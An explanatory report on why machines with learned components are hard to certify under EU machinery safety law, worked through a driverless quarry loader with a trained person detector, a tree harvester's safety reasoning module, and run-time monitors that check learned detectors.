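# Why machines with learned components are hard to certify: run-time failures, algorithmic failures and behaviour specified by data

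## How a machine is shown to be safe, and what a learned component changes

Machinery safety is the part of engineering and law that aims to prevent machines from injuring people who use them or work near them. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets legal safety requirements before putting it on the market, and technical standards describe accepted ways of doing so. Those standards were developed for machines whose controls follow rules written by a programmer or electrician, such as "cut the motor when the guard opens". Some newer machines contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component can pick out a person in a camera image, a task that nobody has managed to reduce to written rules. It is also much harder to certify, partly because it makes errors more often than a safety switch does, and partly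 because the standards are based on the assumption that an engineer can state in advance what counts as an error.

Showing that a machine is safe matters most for heavy machines that move among people. *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (de Koning, 2025) reports that the EU recorded about 3,286 deaths and 2.97 million non-fatal accidents at work in 2022, most of them in sectors such as mining, manufacturing, farming, forestry and construction. Loss of control of a machine is often the cause. Accidents on this scale explain why the law is strict, but the figures include accidents that didn't involve automated machines, so they don't show whether automation makes work safer or more dangerous.

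The example is a driverless wheel loader, an earth-moving machine with four large wheels and a bucket at the front. It carries gravel from a stockpile to a hopper in a quarry yard, and it must stop for the truck drivers and maintenance workers who sometimes walk there. The loader and its figures are invented, but the process it must go through before it can be sold is real.

### From the legal requirements to the CE mark

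The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) is in force until January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces it and adds rules for some learning systems. Both list the essential health and safety requirements that a machine must legally meet before its manufacturer can sell it in the EU. These requirements are broad. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), the Directive requires only that a fault in control software not lead to a hazardous situation. This summary is a little narrow, since the Directive also mentions errors in the control system's logic. The standards cover how engineers should look for such faults and how rare the faults must be.

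To sell the loader, the manufacturer assesses it against these requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. *Standards and Safety*, a CERN overview (Dassa, 2026), explains that by signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting every European requirement that applies. For most machines, no outsider checks the design first. For certain categories specified by law, the manufacturer may have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess whether products conform to EU law.

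Harmonised standards make this assessment manageable. These are European standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow them must prove that the machine meets those requirements.

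Dassa gives an example from pressure equipment, where the same mechanism applies. CERN made a four-litre vessel for carbon dioxide. The material of the body conformed to harmonised standards, but the material of the domed ends conformed to an American standard, so CERN had to produce a separate appraisal showing that it met the European requirements. The gap was narrow, and engineers have long known how to measure the strength of steel.

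The set of standards that carry a presumption of conformity changes over time. The European Commission publishes a summary of the references to standards under the Machinery Directive, including withdrawn ones, but the summary has no legal effect. *Why does presumption of conformity matter* (2026), a guide from the certification company Intertek, warns that manufacturers do not yet know which standards and editions the Official Journal will cite, and that a cited standard may be out of date or not cover the machine at hand. It gives the example of ISO 10218-1, a standard for industrial robots, which has a newer edition that the Official Journal does not cite under the Directive.

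*AI at work* (2021) describes three layers of machine-safety standards. ISO 12100, the only type-A standard, gives general principles for design and risk assessment. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety across many machines, such as ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems. Type-C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO, the international standards organisation, has drafted a revision of ISO 12100 with an annex on using the layers together. In that annex, applying a suitable type-C standard is a separate step.

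The natural type-C standard for a wheel loader is EN 474-1, on earth-moving machinery. A draft amendment from CEN, the European standards committee, *EN 474-1:2022/prA1* (2025), would add one sentence to the standard's scope: "This document does not deal with autonomous mobile machinery." If this is adopted, the manufacturer of a driverless loader could not use EN 474-1 to gain a presumption of conformity for its autonomous operation. This would be true even if the control system contained no machine learning, so some of the difficulty comes from removing the driver rather than from the learned component.

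### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

ISO 12100 and the Directive describe the same iterative process. The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk of each from the severity and probability of the possible harm. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it and repeats the process with the altered design. Some risk may remain at the end. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which differs between applications.

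The loader's limits might be one fenced yard, day and night, dry or wet, at no more than 10 km/h. Foreseeable misuse includes a truck driver taking a short cut behind the machine. The main hazard is that the loader runs someone over or crushes them against the pile.

ISO 12100 also sets an order for the remedies, as Adler and Klaes describe. Inherently safe design comes first, which means removing the hazard or limiting it at the source, here with the low top speed. If that is not enough, the manufacturer adds technical protection, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown. The manufacturer may rely on information, such as warning signs, only for the risk that then remains. Truck drivers have to get down from their cabs in this yard, so a fence cannot keep everyone out, although that would be better than any sensor. The loader therefore needs technical protection that stops it when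 someone is in the way.

That protection is a safety function, which a 2023 report on mining machines by VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, defines as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Conventionally, a laser scanner on the loader measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. At 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second, the loader travels 0.8 m during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and another 1.9 m while braking at 2 m/s², for a total of just under 2.8 m. The manufacturer rounds this up to 4 m and specifies that if any object comes within that distance ahead, the machine must cut the drive and apply the brakes within 0.3 seconds, then stay at standstill until an operator resets it. Standstill is the safe state, in which the loader no longer threatens anyone.

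An engineer can test every part of that rule. Put a post at 3.9 m and the loader must stop.

### Performance levels and diagnostic coverage

ISO 13849-1 grades how reliable a safety function has to be, using performance levels (PL) from a to e. Construction machinery also has its own newer series, ISO 19014, which *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) mentions, but ISO 13849-1 is the general standard and is easier to follow.

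The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are in the danger zone, and whether they could normally get out of the way. A loader can kill, so the injury counts as serious. The standard's decision chart then gives PL c if people are seldom in the loader's path and could step aside, PL d if only one of these is true, and PL e if neither is. Suppose the manufacturer arrives at PL d.

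Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The last column of the table converts that range into years of continuous running for one machine.

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Average time to such a failure |
|---|---|---|
| c | from 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
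| e | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. It does not always cause an accident, because the machine's path may be empty at the time. A thousand loaders that each work 2,000 hours a year run for two million hours in total, so at a dangerous failure rate just under the ceiling for PL d, about two of them would lose their stopping function every year.

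Four properties of the control system go into the calculation: its architecture (e.g. whether a second channel takes over when one fails), the quality of its components, its resistance to a single cause that disables both channels, and its diagnostic coverage. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the system's own checks detect:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_D is the total rate of dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of those that the checks detect. Say the loader's scanner, controller and brake valve together have 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the self-tests detect 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ of them. The diagnostic coverage is then 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%, which ISO 13849-1 classes as medium (90% to just below 99%). When a test detects a failure, the controller stops the loader and the manufacturer loses some working time. The remaining 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour stay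 hidden until a person walks in front of the machine or a mechanic finds the defect.

These self-tests work because the designer knew what a correct result would look like, so each test has something to compare with. The controller sends a short pulse down a wire and checks that it comes back. Two processors do the same calculation, and the machine stops if their results differ. The scanner measures the dirt on its own window.

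### Random failures and systematic errors

All these rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay welding shut or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can predict which part will fail or when, but the failure rate across many thousands of identical parts is fairly stable, so engineers can use it in calculations.

Systematic errors come from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture or instructions, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer typed 0.4 m where the rule required 4 m, every loader in the series is delivered with the mistake, and a second processor running the same program will not catch it. Adler and Klaes point out that because software does not wear out, functional-safety standards treat every software fault as systematic and apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults.

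The standards address systematic errors by prescribing how engineers should work. The usual scheme is the V-model, which the National Academies describe as a path from requirements through design to testing. Engineers refine the requirements into a design and then into code, and afterwards test each stage against the document it came from. The higher the required level, the stricter the reviews and tests. Adler and Klaes note that the standards contain no measure of how effective any of these practices is, a weakness that predates machine learning. Engineers trust the practices because of long experience with familiar kinds of software.

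### Six limits on conformity

*Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery* (De Koning and Ghabcheloo, 2023) examines where this route fails for heavy mobile machines. At higher levels of automation, the operator no longer has full control and the machine itself becomes the controller. Existing standards do not cover the resulting safety requirements, so it is hard for a manufacturer to build in a level of safety that it can justify.

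Their aim was to find out which features of such machines the existing EU rules cannot accommodate. They presented the work at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York in February 2023. It begins with a survey of recent research on safer automated systems and goes on to the conformance process and its limits as automation increases. With the help of a worked example, de Koning and Ghabcheloo then identify six topics that limit conformity:

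- run-time failures;
- algorithmic failures;
- convoluted architectural design patterns;
- data-driven intended behaviour;
- quality integration;
- limitations of formal verification, i.e. of mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

De Koning's 2025 summary keeps the list with slightly different wording, such as "complex" for "convoluted". This report focuses on run-time failures, algorithmic failures and data-driven intended behaviour because they most directly affect what a trained component does when a person is in front of the machine. Architecture, integration and formal verification concern how engineers assemble and prove large systems, and they would be difficult with conventional software too.

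One worked example can show that an obstacle exists, but not how often manufacturers run into it. *An exploratory study of software* (2023) offers some support from the industry, based on interviews with 16 software professionals from 13 companies that make or automate heavy mobile machines. It lists the functional safety of autonomous machines among the major problem areas that need more research, along with the lack of established software standards. The interviewees write the software rather than certify it, so the study shows where they find difficulty, not how a certifier would rule.

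De Koning thinks the new Regulation has made it harder to make automated machines safer, because manufacturers cannot tell which standards they should meet, or to what extent, to conform. She proposes a "safety reasoning module", a component that would continuously assess risks from sensor data and coordinate the response, while ordinary safety functions carried it out. *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (2025) examines one use case in off-road machinery and concludes that the desired risk reduction may not be feasible there.

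### The same loader with a trained person detector

A manufacturer might give up the laser scanner because its rule covers any object within 4 m, including a pile of gravel. A loader that obeyed the rule strictly could never fill its bucket. The manufacturer could switch the scanner off close to the pile, but a worker may be standing there. More generally, Adler and Klaes write that simple protective measures reduce performance because they respond in the same way whatever the situation, whereas a measure that distinguishes between situations can keep both safety and output but is far harder to assure.

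So the manufacturer fits a camera and a neural network. The network is trained by supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer. Here they mark the people in, say, 40,000 photographs from quarries and building sites, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the marks. Under the new rule, the machine stops if the network outputs "person" within 4 m. The brakes, valve and controller are unchanged, with the same failure rates and self-tests.

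The first difficulty arises before anything is built, when ISO 12100 and the V-model call for a description of what the function must do. Under the limit called data-driven intended behaviour, the dataset partly or wholly defines what the machine is meant to do, and there is no complete written specification. "Stop for a person" leaves unclear whether a pair of legs below a raised bucket, someone lying down, or a worker in a rain cape with the hood up counts as a person. This didn't matter for the scanner, because its rule was about distance. For the detector, what counts as a person depends on what the photographs happened to contain and how the people who labelled them handled doubtful cases.

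An engineer reviewing a written specification can notice that a line is missing, but nothing in a set of 40,000 photographs shows that one kind is missing. Testing is also harder, because a tester needs a requirement to test against, and a second set of photographs from the same quarries is likely to have the same gaps. Adler and Klaes add that learned models are developed so differently from ordinary software that the tables of recommended measures in functional-safety standards do not suit them. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* reported in 2020 that those standards did not recommend the use of AI, and that no technical document then gave concrete requirements for a learned system that would satisfy them.

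If the manufacturer gets past this, the next step is the performance level. An algorithmic failure is a harmful output from an algorithm that runs as built on working hardware. For example, a worker crouches beside the pile to free a stone from a conveyor, and the network outputs "gravel". The camera is working and the processor has carried out every multiplication correctly. The same image would produce the same output again, so the standards would call this a systematic error. Unlike with the mistyped distance, however, no programmer can point to the wrong line of code.

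The hardware calculation for PL d does not change when the detector is introduced, because it has no term for people the network misses. Adler and Klaes estimate the probability of misclassification in common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. They compare this with SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level on a related scale, where a function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands.

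That comparison uses SIL 4, the strictest level, which machines do not normally need. PL e corresponds to SIL 3 and PL d to SIL 2. The camera also takes many images while somebody crosses the yard, so the system can get one image wrong and still detect the person.

Even under milder assumptions, the failure rate is too high. If people cross the loader's path twice an hour and the detector fails to see the person throughout just one crossing in a thousand, it misses 2 × 10⁻³ crossings per hour, about 2,000 times the ceiling for PL d. Additional images help less than one would hope, because a detector that misses a crouching man in one image tends to miss him in the next, when his posture and the light are the same. The rate is also less stable than a relay's failure rate. It depends on who works in the yard, what they wear and the position of the sun, and it may change when a new contractor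 arrives.

The Directive's wording on errors in control logic arguably covers such a case, so the manufacturer may well have a legal duty, but it has no machinery standard that turns that duty into something it can measure. Car makers have ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles on the "safety of the intended functionality". The National Academies describe it as the complement to functional safety for systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

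Once the loader is working, safety depends on its self-tests. A run-time failure occurs during operation and has to be detected and handled as it happens. For example, low sun or dust on the lens can leave hardly anything visible in the image, while the network still outputs "no person". A driver who couldn't see would slow down, and the scanner would measure the dirt on its window and trigger a stop. The controller behind the network can't detect the failure, because it receives a well-formed signal identical to the one for an empty yard and has no correct answer to compare it with.

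Diagnostic coverage can't be calculated for missed people, because both λ_D and λ_DD are unknown. An engineer can still state it for the processor, perhaps at 99%, but a high figure there is no evidence about missed people. The response is also less simple. With the scanner, the loader could always stop when there was doubt. If it now stopped at every doubtful image, it might stand still for half the morning. Adler and Klaes also point out that a shutdown can be dangerous in the wrong situation. An example would be a loader braking hard on a wet ramp with a full bucket raised.

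One accident can involve all three limits. If the photographs contained no rain capes, the network may label a worker wearing one as "gravel", and the loader drives on because no check flags the image as unfamiliar. Distinguishing the limits is useful because their remedies differ. Better data would help with the missing capes, and a more suitable algorithm might handle some of these cases without that data. A check during operation could catch the remaining cases, including ones nobody anticipated.

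Adler and Klaes conclude that it is hardly possible to show compliance with a functional-safety standard when AI performs a safety-relevant function, and that Europe may therefore shut out machines that would have made work safer. The loader example supports the first claim well. The second is conjecture from researchers who were proposing a different method of assurance. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the manufacturer may legally offer other proof. CERN did this for two pieces of steel, with an appraisal whose form and content were familiar to everyone involved. For a person detector, the manufacturer would first have to persuade others what such an appraisal should contain.

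A more modest option is to keep using the scanner to stop the loader and use the network only to slow it earlier or warn the operator. The safety function then remains conventional, and the standards apply as before. This works wherever distance alone is enough to decide when to stop, such as on the haul road between the pile and the hopper. It does not work at the face of the pile, because the loader has to drive into the pile but stop for an obstacle at the same distance.

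## A tree harvester that must stop within half a second

At the face of the pile, the driverless loader needs protection that can distinguish between situations, which De Koning intends her safety reasoning module to provide. In *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (*Safety Science*, April 2025), she, Tatiana Minav and Reza Ghabcheloo set out what such a module would need on a tree harvester and judged whether existing technology could meet those requirements. They did not build the module.

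### The task and the person in the cab

A cut-to-length harvester fells a tree, strips its branches, cuts the stem into logs and sorts them where the tree stood. A second machine, the forwarder, then carries the logs out of the forest. Bolding, Conrad and colleagues (2025) trace the method to the Nordic countries in the 1970s and describe its present form as using these two machines together. The harvester does most of its work with a head at the end of a crane. The head grips the stem, and powered rollers pull it lengthwise through the head, a movement called log feeding. Knives shear off the branches as the stem passes, and a saw cuts it when the right length has gone through.

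Modern harvesters measure a stem's length and diameter as it passes through the head, and follow digital instructions on where to cut it (Ågren and Nordström, 2022). The operator must still record the species and any defects that affect quality, such as rot, which can move a log into a cheaper grade. The operator therefore has to look at the stem while the head feeds it.

The Tampere study automates the feeding that this inspection requires. The operator becomes a supervisor who steps in only when an event requires it, which the study calls event-based intervention. In principle, a supervisor can work from a distance and oversee several machines, but for stem inspection the supervisor currently has to be in the cab. A feeding error could therefore injure the person whose judgement the machine relies on, so the safety system has to reduce the risk further than it would if the cab were empty.

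Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025) describes the task as deliberately difficult, because a failure could put the supervisor at serious risk. Accidents with conventional machines illustrate the danger. The BC Forest Safety Council's *Log intrusions into cab of machines* collects alerts from New Zealand about stems or logs that entered the cabs of a forwarder, a harvester and a processor, a machine that trims and cuts trees after felling. According to the council's *Stem enters Processor NZ* (2021), a runaway tree reached the processor's cab because the stockpile beside the machine had grown so high. The cab's protective structure saved the operator from significant harm, but the escape hatch had no guard and faced the stockpile whenever the processor turned away to put down wood.

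WorkSafe New Zealand reported an accident caused by unintended feeding during a repair. The owner of a logging crew, who did not normally operate the machine, pressed the wrong button on the joystick. The head fed out the log it was holding, and the log clipped a service manager at about head height. The manager needed only first aid.

A person was at the joystick in that accident, and the runaway tree came from a stockpile, so neither case can be used to estimate how often an automated head would make a dangerous error. They do show that a single wrong command can launch a log at someone, and that a strong cab still has weak points. Under ISO 12100's order of remedies, a manufacturer would deal with those weak points first. It could guard the hatch, allow feeding only when the stem points away from the cab, or feed more slowly. These measures reduce output or worsen the supervisor's view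 of the stem, and the control system has to deal with any risk that remains.

### Why the supervisor is too slow

In this example, the head swings out of position and feeds a stem towards the cab at 4 metres per second. The speed and timings are invented, but they are realistic enough to show the problem. An alert supervisor might need one second to notice the movement, understand it and press a stop button, and the stem travels 4 m in that time. It travels another 0.4 m in the 0.1 seconds the hydraulics take to respond, and a further 0.4 m in the 0.2 seconds the rollers take to bring it to rest. The total is 4.8 m, so if the cab is 4 m away, the stem hits the window even though the supervisor pressed the button correctly.

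That one-second estimate is optimistic for a supervisor who has watched stems pass safely all morning. The supervisor is also inspecting the wood, and may be looking at a patch of rot while the other end of the stem moves towards them. De Koning told Tampere University that "Automation doesn't remove the risk. It just moves it." Here, the risk moves from the operator's mistakes in controlling the feed to the machine's mistakes, which the same person has to catch.

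### What the module would do

De Koning explains the module by contrasting it with a conventional safety function, the light curtain. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the machine stops immediately whenever something interrupts a beam. The response is the same for an arm and a falling branch, so the curtain does not need to distinguish between them.

The safety reasoning module would sit above such functions and decide which of them the situation requires. De Koning leaves open whether the module would use written rules or AI.

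During log feeding, the module could work as follows. Sensors measure the position of the head and the direction and speed of the stem. The module calculates the path of the stem's end over the next second and compares it with the position of the cab. If the path stays clear, feeding continues. If it passes close to the cab, the module commands a slower feed, and if it leads into the cab, a stop. A conventional function then closes the valve that drives the rollers.

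Unlike a light curtain, the module can give an intermediate order to slow down. The study requires the module to reduce the risk while preserving the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively, which depends largely on speed. At 1 metre per second, a supervisor with the same one-second reaction would stop the stem after about 1.1 m, compared with 4.8 m at full speed. The module would give the person more time, but the machine would feed at a quarter of the speed. A machine that always fed at 1 metre per second would be just as safe and would not need the module, but its owner would lose output on every stem, including the harmless ones.

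Dividing the work this way keeps the last step simple, so an engineer can test the valve and its controller in the usual manner. But the stop happens only if the module signals for it, so a manufacturer would also have to show that the module's outputs are reliable.

If the module used written rules, engineers could at least inspect them for mistakes. A module with a learned component could itself have an algorithmic failure, like the loader's person detector, even though it is meant to catch run-time failures.

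### The half-second budget

According to Tampere University, the module would monitor the machine's behaviour and stop the process within half a second if it detected danger. The table shows one plausible way to divide that time among the steps that must happen in sequence, again for a stem moving at 4 metres per second. Only the half-second total comes from the Tampere concept.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Movement of the stem |
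|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Two images at 20 images per second show the stem's position and direction | 0.10 s | 0.4 m |
| Computing | The module predicts the path and decides | 0.10 s | 0.4 m |
| Actuation | The valve closes and the hydraulic pressure changes | 0.10 s | 0.4 m |
| Stopping | The rollers slow the stem to a standstill | 0.20 s | 0.4 m |
| Total | | 0.50 s | 1.6 m |

The stem now stops after 1.6 m, a third of the distance it travelled when the supervisor had to react, which justifies automating the intervention. The time allowed is short, though, and different limits apply to each stage.

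Physics limits how quickly the rollers can stop the stem in the last stage. Stopping a 500 kg stem from 4 metres per second in 0.2 seconds takes a deceleration of 20 m/s², so the rollers must apply a force of 10 kilonewtons, about twice the stem's weight. The force needed is proportional to the stem's mass. The rollers apply it by gripping bark that may be wet or loose, and if they slip, the stem travels further, however quickly the computer responded.

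In the first two stages, greater certainty takes more time. One blurred image might make a safe stem look dangerous, so the designer could have the module wait for three more images before it acts. At 20 images per second, this takes another 0.15 seconds, during which the stem moves another 0.6 m. The total is then 0.65 seconds, which exceeds the half-second limit. A second sensor and processor that check the first pair would improve reliability, but comparing their results also takes time.

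What the half-second limit requires also depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the stem begins to move dangerously, the half second has to cover all four stages. If it starts at detection, sensing and much of the computing take additional time, and at 4 metres per second the stem comes 0.4 m closer with every additional 0.1 seconds. The university's wording fits the second reading more naturally, but the safety of the person in the cab depends on the total time from when the stem begins to move dangerously.

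### Why the design fell short

The study finds that the limits of existing hardware and software prevent a module from achieving the risk reduction needed for feeding with an occupied cab while also conforming to machine-safety standards. Its abstract does not single out a sensor, processor or valve as the cause.

An injury from the stem could be fatal, the supervisor is exposed all day, and someone in a cab seat can hardly step aside. On the decision chart in ISO 13849-1, these three conditions lead to PL e, the strictest performance level. Every part of the system that protects the supervisor would have to contribute to that reliability, including sensors that work among sawdust, snow and vibration, and the system would still have to stop the machine within half a second.

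According to Tampere University, current safety rules and hardware are not fully ready for highly automated machines, and many standards ignore how hard it is for a person to step in when events move fast. A faster sensor or a better-proven processor would therefore solve only part of the problem. If a standard counts on a supervisor who in practice cannot react in time, better equipment will not correct the standard, and a manufacturer could follow it and still leave someone in danger.

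It is uncertain how far the result extends to other machines. The researchers examined only one task, chosen because it was hard, and built no hardware. The university's account describes "testing" the idea in a difficult situation, but it also says that someone has to build the design to find out whether it is truly useful. Building it might reveal problems with vibration or dirt that the design study missed. It might also show that a cheap change, such as moving the cab window or restricting the crane, removes most of the risk.

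The harvester is easier than the loader in one respect. The person sits in a known place, so the module only has to follow a stem, without needing a definition of what counts as a person. The researchers still could not find a design that met the requirements with existing technology. An automated machine can therefore fail to conform for reasons other than an incomplete specification.

At 10 km/h, the loader needs about 1.7 seconds to react and brake to a standstill, more than three times what the harvester is allowed. A reasoning module might therefore work better on slower machines, and the researchers believe that the mining and construction industries could adapt the concept. But nobody can determine in advance where those machines will encounter people and objects. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, says that unforeseen situations are frequent off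 the road, and considers the lack of reliability and of proof of safety a factor limiting the large-scale use of autonomous machines there.

### Levels of controllability

Whether a supervisor can make up for what a module misses depends on the hazard. De Koning's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Safety in Highly Automated Off-Road Mobile Machinery*, includes a method for assessing this. In car safety, "controllability" is the chance that a driver or someone nearby can avoid harm after a fault. De Koning redefines it as the ability of a highly automated off-road machine to prevent harm through its own timely reactions and the supervisor's event-based intervention. She divides it into five levels.

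The method considers two properties. Machine awareness of the hazard is how well the system perceives the risk, from full awareness to none. The degree of decision-making is how well the machine can respond, assessed relative to human reaction times. The resulting level is meant to guide design and testing so that the machine does not depend on a person to do what people cannot.

Awareness and decision-making distinguish harvester cases that an ordinary hazard list might put in one line. If the sensors follow the stem correctly and the module can stop it in time, both properties are high and the supervisor has little to do. If the sensors follow the stem correctly but the rollers slip, the machine has detected the hazard but cannot deal with it. Warning the supervisor would be of little use, because the supervisor is even slower than the machine. If sawdust covers the camera and the module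 continues to report a clear path, awareness is absent and the supervisor is the only remaining protection. The supervisor may be able to react in time when the stem is moving at 1 metre per second, but not at 4 metres per second.

Before the machine goes into the forest, an engineer can use this assessment to find hazards that the machine does not detect and the person is too slow to handle. To do so, the engineer has to rate the machine's awareness in advance. That is feasible for a sensor with known blind spots, but much harder for a learned component like the loader's detector, whose lapses vary with the conditions. Statistical monitors are designed to detect such lapses as they occur. De Koning leaves open how effective her assessment will be in design work and whether it needs further changes to account for human supervision.

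### The supervisor as a safety measure

Psychologists and engineers have long doubted that a person will notice when an automated machine goes wrong, though many safety arguments assume it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, discuss how people who oversee a reliable system tend to become complacent or rely on it too much, and so miss its failures. Heikoop and colleagues expect similar trouble in partly automated cars, with drivers losing track of what is happening or mistaking which mode the car is in.

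The supervisor of a harvester would get little practice at reacting to failures. A machine that processes a stem every minute for eight hours a day handles 480 stems a day, or 96,000 in a working year of 200 days. If the control system sent one stem in 100,000 towards the cab, the supervisor would face this event about once a year, without warning, and would have well under a second to react. If the automation were ten times more reliable, the event would happen about once in ten years, and the supervisor would have longer to stop expecting it.

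De Koning accepts the objection. In Tampere University's *Marea de Koning* (2025), which announced her doctoral defence, she says that people struggle to monitor complex automated systems for long periods, and that doing so can reduce alertness, slow reactions and cause psychological fatigue. She calls this a major unsolved limitation. She still concludes that human oversight is necessary for now, because machines fail despite careful engineering and somebody has to deal with the failures that engineers did not anticipate. EU law is moving in the same direction, since the new Machinery Regulation will not allow an autonomous mobile machine to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. She argues that where removing the person is not viable, manufacturers have to balance hardware, software and human factors to reduce the risk enough.

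The objection and the reply are compatible if the manufacturer relies on the supervisor only for what a person can do. Someone in the cab can notice that the head is jammed, that the machine has misjudged a slope or that a hiker has entered the felling area, because these situations usually leave several seconds or minutes to respond. The supervisor can do almost nothing about a stem that reaches the cab in one second. If the manufacturer counted on the supervisor in that case, the risk assessment would look complete, but the window would be the only effective protection for the person in the cab.

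The other possibility is to take the supervisor out of the cab. According to the study, the supervisor currently has to be there to inspect stems, but a good enough camera image might make it possible to do this from elsewhere. A poor image would then mainly cost the owner money through misgraded logs, and a wrongly fed stem would hit an empty cab. People on the ground near the machine would still be at risk, and the supervisor could notice them only on a screen, possibly while watching several other machines.

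## Monitors that check a learned detector while it runs

A run-time monitor is a separate check that runs alongside a component and triggers a safe response when the component's output seems untrustworthy. The quarry loader needs one for its person detector because a supervisor otherwise has no way to know when the network has missed someone. The loader already runs many automatic tests, but these check for broken parts rather than missed detections.

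### Why the ordinary tests pass

Suppose a worker kneels in drifting dust beside the pile and the network outputs "gravel". The controller runs its self-tests in the same second, but they all pass and the loader keeps moving. In the memory test, the sum of the network's stored numbers matches the value recorded at the factory. The processor gets the known answer to a sample calculation, and the camera delivers its images on time and at a normal exposure. The controller could even run the network on a stored photograph of a person, and the network would output "person", as it did on the day of delivery.

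Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, explain that predicting a learned model's errors is a different kind of task from conventional monitoring, which follows rules for detecting hardware errors and software crashes. A monitor has no correct answer for a new image to compare with the detector's output, so it has to use indirect evidence, such as how unusual the image is, how uncertain the detector is, or what another sensor measures in the same place.

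### Scoring unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train a learned component. The simplest monitors for such inputs measure the image and ignore the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a detector that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It works in three steps:

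1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a curve to the spread of each property and mark off its extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.
3. In operation, compute the same four numbers for each new image, and reject the image if any of them is extreme.

If the four properties varied independently and each check excluded 1% of the training images, the monitor would reject about 4% (1 − 0.99⁴) of images just like the training ones, and these would be false alarms. SMIRK, a research system for emergency braking in cars, also checks its inputs.

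A picture can have ordinary brightness and still show something new, so other monitors use the network's internal values, called features. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested one on a person detector. It stores the features of training images in which the detector found everybody. For a new image x with features z(x), the score is the distance to z₅, the fifth-nearest stored example:

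s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₅‖

The machine stops if s(x) exceeds a threshold. An engineer can set the threshold by scoring a fresh batch of ordinary images and choosing the value that, say, 5% of the scores exceed. This requires no images of people the detector missed. It fixes the false-alarm rate on ordinary images but does not determine how many of the detector's errors the monitor will catch.

### Estimating the detector's uncertainty

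Most detectors attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each object they report, and a monitor can reject objects with low scores. Mohseni and colleagues warn that these scores do not fully represent the uncertainty of complex networks, so a monitor that relies on them is not guaranteed to predict failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

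Comparing several networks gives a better estimate of uncertainty. Say five networks, trained separately on the same photographs, give scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 for "person" at one spot. The average is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so a monitor with a limit of 0.2 on the standard deviation would stop the loader. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it several times with different parts switched off at random. Both methods multiply the computing work, which matters on a machine with half a second to stop. Both can also produce a low spread when the answer is wrong. If the photographs contained no rain capes, all five networks may agree that a person wearing one is "gravel", and the monitor would not detect the error.

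A detector that overlooks a person completely may report no object there, which leaves a monitor no confidence score to check. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how much this matters for a car's LiDAR detector, which finds objects from the distances that laser pulses measure. They used the AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen frame with a missed object than to a randomly chosen frame without one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that raised the alarm when the detector's confidence was low scored 0.436, worse than chance. The researchers think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, some of which the detector reports with high confidence.

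Their own monitor, TRIM, is a small second network trained on examples of the detector's failures. For each frame, it summarises the detector's features by their average, spread, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. It then takes the summaries of four successive frames and outputs the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest one. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame.

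### Overriding the detector with a simpler channel

A monitor can also measure the scene independently of the detector. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor of this kind designed for self-driving cars. The learned system drives, while a conventional program separates LiDAR points on the ground from points above it and groups those above it into obstacles. If the program finds an obstacle that the detector has not reported, and a collision is possible, the monitor overrides the learned system and takes corrective action.

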